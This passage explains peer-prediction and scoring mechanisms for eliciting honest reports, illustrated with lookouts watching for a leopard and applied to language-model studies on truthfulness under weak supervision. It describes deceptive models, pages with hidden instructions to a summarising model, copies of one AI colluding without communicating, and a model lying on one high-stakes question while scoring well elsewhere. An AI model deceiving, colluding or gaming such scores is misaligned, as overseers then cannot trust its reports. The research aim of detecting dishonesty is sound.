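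This could help with the honest outlier. If the score is one minus the squared error, the thorn watcher who believes the probability is 47% expects to score 0.75 and expects the others, at 10%, to score 0.61. If $c$ is one half, he should wager 0.14. The others know that only he can see the thorn, so they should wager almost nothing. The weighted average is then close to 47%, whereas the median was 10%.

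In Luo and colleagues' experiments, each model trained a small network to choose wagers based on the model's internal state and past payouts. In one test, four copies of a medical model answered biomedical questions, and a randomly chosen copy received the relevant abstract each time. Weighting the copies' answers equally gave 71.7% accuracy. Weighting them by wager gave 87.0%, close to the 87.6% of a copy that always had the abstract. With eight copies, accuracy fell to 67.2% under equal weights but stayed at 87.1% under wagers.

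Another test used questions where good evidence should make a forecaster less certain. Weighting four models by their confidence gave an average divergence from the correct probabilities of 0.61, compared with 0.26 for plain averaging and 0.02 for wagering.

The gains were smaller when the models were different and had no private information. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, wagering scored 86.8%, compared with 85.2% for equal weights and 87.2% for the best model alone. All four models lost money on average, though two of the losses were within the margin of error. Participants free to leave might have stopped betting.

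Bettors can also profit when others disagree. If two others with equal wagers say 50% and 90%, a bettor who knows nothing can say 70% and beat their average score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens. Luo and colleagues' second version removes this guaranteed profit by scoring the others' average forecast instead of averaging their scores, but a bettor may then expect to earn more when a rival's forecast improves.

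By the same arithmetic, observers can gain by colluding under the ordinary Brier score. If the observers who believe 50% and 90% both report 70%, their combined fine falls by 0.08 whether or not the event happens, and their reports no longer show that they disagreed. Neyman constructs a class of proper payment schemes that prevents such collusion.

### Paying for a prediction of someone else's report

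If nobody will ever find out whether the leopard was there, the combiner can compare a report only with other reports. Paying observers when their reports agree isn't enough to make them honest. Suppose lookouts A and B both watch the thorn, with the usual error rates and a 10% prior. If A sees a leopard, A's probability that B will report one rises from 17% to 43%. That is still below half, so A is more likely to agree with B by reporting "nothing".

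Peer prediction rewards a report for how well it helps predict another observer's report. The combiner works out the probability of B's report with and without A's report, and pays A the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\text{payment to A}=\ln\frac{P(\text{B's report}\mid\text{A's report})}{P(\text{B's report})}$$

| A reports | B reports a leopard | B reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| a leopard | +0.93 | −0.37 |
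| nothing | −0.37 | +0.06 |

If B is honest and A has seen a leopard, A can expect 0.18 for saying so and −0.13 for denying it. If A has seen nothing, A can expect 0.01 for saying so and −0.22 for raising a false alarm. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither lookout can gain by lying while the other is honest.

But honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. Averaged over all nights, two honest lookouts earn 0.04 each. If both always say "nothing", they each earn 0.06 without looking, and if both always say "leopard", they each earn 0.93. In these uninformative equilibria, a lookout who switched to honesty would earn less.

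### Taking the profit out of empty agreement

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks each observer for an answer and a prediction of how the others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, and scores the predictions with a proper scoring rule. Suppose a large group watches the thorn and a leopard is there. About 80% say "leopard", but the geometric mean of their predictions (the average used in the logarithmic pool) is only 33%, so "leopard" scores ln(0.80/0.33), or 0.88. If everyone always says "leopard", everyone also predicts it, and the answer scores zero. The combiner doesn't need the prior, but the observers have to share one, and each must predict the whole distribution of answers.

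Multi-task methods compare reports across many similar questions. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a simple one in 2013. It rewards two observers by the rate at which they agree on the same question, minus the rate at which their answers to different questions match. When A and B report honestly, they agree about the same night 80.6% of the time, and A's report for one night matches B's for another 71.8% of the time. Their reward is the difference, 0.088. If both always say "nothing", both rates are 100% and the reward is zero.

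Yuqing Kong's determinant-based score needs fewer questions. For a batch of nights, the combiner counts how often both lookouts reported a leopard ($n_{11}$), only A did ($n_{10}$), only B did ($n_{01}$) and neither did ($n_{00}$). The determinant is

$$D=n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}$$

For each batch of two-choice questions, the combiner counts how often each pair of answers from lookouts A and B occurs, puts the four counts in a two-by-two table, and calculates the table's determinant. With counts of 3 and 1 in the first row and 0 and 6 in the second, the determinant is 3 × 6 − 1 × 0 = 18. If either lookout always gives the same answer, it is zero. The combiner pays the product of the determinants from two separate batches, which is never negative on average. Four questions are enough in principle, according to *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu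 and colleagues, 2025). If A randomly reverses 10% of its reports, the expected determinant falls to 80% of its honest value and the expected payment to 64%. However, if A reverses every report, both determinants change sign and the payment stays the same.

The table gives each method's average reward in the leopard example, using one determinant calculated from probabilities instead of counts. The scales differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

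| Method | Everyone honest | Everyone always says "leopard" | Everyone always says "nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| Simple peer prediction | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Bayesian truth serum, answers only | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Same question minus different questions | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Determinant | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

A general principle covers several of these designs. In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) propose paying for the mutual information between two observers' reports, which is how much one report reveals about the other. They choose measures of it that fall when an observer distorts or blurs what it saw, so distortion can't raise the payment.

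### Sensors in private hands

A city could map air pollution by paying residents to run sensors, but residents might send made-up readings. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) proposes a payment scheme meant to discourage this. The city publishes a distribution $R$ of past reports and compares each new report with one from another sensor. If both report the value $r$, the payment is $1/R(r)$, so matching on a rare value pays more.

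Suppose the published figures for a street are 70% low, 25% medium and 5% high. A resident whose sensor reads high might still expect a nearby sensor to read low with probability 50%, medium 20% and high 30%. Honestly reporting "high" earns the resident 0.3 / 0.05 = 6 on average, while "low" earns 0.7 and "medium" 0.8. Someone who never measures and relies on the published figures earns 1 on average whatever they report. The centre can subtract 1 from every payment so that guessing earns nothing on average.

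The method works if a reading raises the owner's probability for that value by a larger proportion than for any other, and if residents start from a common belief close to the published one. Suppose everybody can see smoke from a fire, but the published figures are out of date. A resident whose sensor reads low may still expect a 40% chance of "high" nearby, and so would earn 8 by falsely reporting "high". Faltings and colleagues call such lies helpful because they correct the published figures faster. They prove that the figures still converge to the truth if the residents' shared belief is better informed than the published one.

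Residents could also agree always to say "high". As those reports filled the public record, the payment for each match would fall from 20 towards 1, or towards zero after the subtraction, but by then the pollution map would be useless.

In simulations based on real pollution measurements, observers who reported honestly earned significantly more than those who reported constant values or copied the current map, and more accurate readings earned them more. Observers could game the scheme only if a majority colluded. Faltings and colleagues also tested the payment in an online poll, and the results were about as accurate as those of a prediction market, in which users bet on outcomes.

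### A small model that scores larger ones

Peer prediction appeals to AI developers because models may soon answer questions that no available judge can check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses the logarithmic payment from the leopard example, but gets the probabilities from a language model called the expert. The expert predicts one participant's answer with and without seeing a second participant's answer, and the difference in log-probability is the second participant's score.

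They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs scored by an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

In a separate test, models answered the same questions honestly and deceptively. A 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest answer higher 78.5% of the time when the participants were 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. When Mistral 7B scored answers from copies of itself, the figure was 53.1%, barely better than chance. Qiu and colleagues explain that an honest participant adds little when the expert is strong enough to work out the answer alone, but a weak expert has to rely on the participants' answers. The trend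 isn't uniform, since a 3-billion-parameter expert scored the larger Qwen's honest answer higher only 44.3% of the time.

The scores' correlation with accuracy also varies by field. It was 0.80 across subjects within mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where subjects with higher scores tended to have lower accuracy. A developer would need to check the method on questions with known answers before relying on it in a new field.

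### Models that judge each other's answers

Chen and colleagues used the determinant-based score to reward three models of about 7 billion parameters for judging whether another model's answers were correct. Over ten rounds, each judge adjusted its probabilities to increase its reward, and the majority verdict was taken as final.

| Questions | Best other method | Peer Elicitation Games |
|---|---|---|
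| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The weakest judge's score on MMLU rose from 42.4% to 69.0% without any fine-tuning. The GPQA result is less encouraging, because guessing on its four-option questions would score 25%.

The proof that honest reporting earns the highest reward assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that the judges process their inputs separately. But separate processing doesn't make errors independent, since the models from different companies often chose the same wrong answer. The experiment shows that the procedure can improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that the judges meet the conditions of the proof.

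### Paying web pages with visibility

A search engine that summarises web pages can reward honest pages by including them. In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025), a language model drafts a summary from other pages and splits it into separate claims. It then records whether the page under review supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. The page's score is its agreement with other pages on the same claim minus its agreement with them across different claims. The final summary leaves out pages that score below 0.06. Since the claims come from other pages, a page's writer can't choose which claims it is judged on.

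Jiang and colleagues tested this with seven pages per question: four reliable ones, one correct but very brief, one deceptive, and one containing hidden instructions to the model.

| Method | Correct answers, 1,100 search questions | Correct answers, 1,299 questions in six fields |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Keeping only claims with majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Filtering by score | 72.3% | 77.1% |

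The filter cost about seven cents per question. It still worked when four extra pages contradicted every claim, and it scored those pages close to zero. A majority-based score rewarded them and ranked the page with hidden instructions above the truthful ones.

These tests favoured the method because a language model had written the reliable pages as paraphrases of a single correct answer. On the real web, accurate pages may disagree on details while inaccurate ones copy a common source. The four colluding pages were also easy to detect, since they gave the same response to every claim. Pages that gave the same detailed false story would agree in the way that raises scores.

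### Agreement about something else

Such collusion can pay better than honesty. Suppose lookouts A and B never look at the thorn but report a leopard on every even date. Their reports always match for the same night and match half the time for different nights, so the multi-task method pays them 0.5 instead of the 0.088 they would earn by reporting honestly. The method removes the reward for always giving the same report, but it still rewards agreement whether it comes from watching for the leopard or from checking the date.

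Observers may have such a common signal without planning it. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies people paid to label data who ask a language model instead of doing the work. These workers agree because the model gave them the same answers. The paper's score measures how strongly workers' answers correlate after taking the model's own labels into account, so agreement that only repeats those labels earns nothing. In the same way, the camp could compare A and B only on even dates, when their reports never vary, so their agreement would earn nothing. But the combiner has to guess which signal the observers share.

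A large colluding group can also make honest observers look dishonest. With Mistral 7B as the expert, Qiu and colleagues found that honest models outscored a single deceiver in a group of four but scored worse when two or three were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed against three deceivers. Copies of one AI model may be able to collude without communicating, because each may arrive at the same strategy.

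Peer prediction also needs overlapping views, so the observer whose evidence is hardest to replace has the weakest reason to report it honestly. If a leopard is equally likely to be in any of the four hiding places, the reed watcher's report gives only a little information about the thorn. Under the logarithmic payment, the thorn watcher's average reward for honesty is then only about an eighth of what it would be with a second thorn watcher. If leopards came to each place independently, the average reward would be zero.

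### When a lie is worth more than the score

All these schemes assume that observers care about the payment and not about what the combiner does with the report. Suppose a lookout believes $q$, faces a Brier fine of $M$ coins per point, and gains $g$ coins for each unit by which the reported probability rises. The report that earns the most is

$$p=q+\frac{g}{2M}$$

as long as this is at most 1. With a fine of 1,000 coins and a stake of 200, someone who believes 70% should report 80%. To keep the distortion below one percentage point, the fine has to be more than fifty times the stake.

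The incentive to lie is stronger when a report can change a decision. Suppose the camp moves out if a lookout reports at least a 50% chance of a leopard, and a thief on watch believes the chance is 10%. Reporting 50% adds 160 coins to his expected fine. If he can steal goats worth 5,000 coins from the empty camp, he gains by lying. To deter him, the fine would have to exceed 31,250 coins per point. An honest report of 47% would then carry an expected fine of about 7,800 coins, so the camp would have to pay a large fee to get anyone to stand watch. Once the camp had moved, it might also never learn whether there had been a leopard.

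A language model raises a further difficulty, because a score influences it mainly through training. Qiu and colleagues show that training on the score can make answers more truthful, but their result doesn't establish how the model would behave if a lie served some other goal. A model could also score well on thousands of ordinary questions, then lie on the one that matters and accept a single bad score.

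The combiner then has to make lying less useful instead of making honesty more rewarding. It can require independent confirmation before any decision that is hard to reverse, which limits what one lie can gain. It can also check a random tenth of the reports and multiply the proper score for those by ten. This gives the same expected reward as checking every report and doesn't depend on other observers' honesty, but a large enough stake in the decision can still outweigh the reward.

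Choosing observers with opposing interests also helps. The owner of the goats would lose them if the camp moved for no reason, so the camp could send the owner to watch the thorn with the thief. If both report a leopard, that is stronger evidence than the same report from two thieves. If they disagree, the camp should send someone else to look before it moves.
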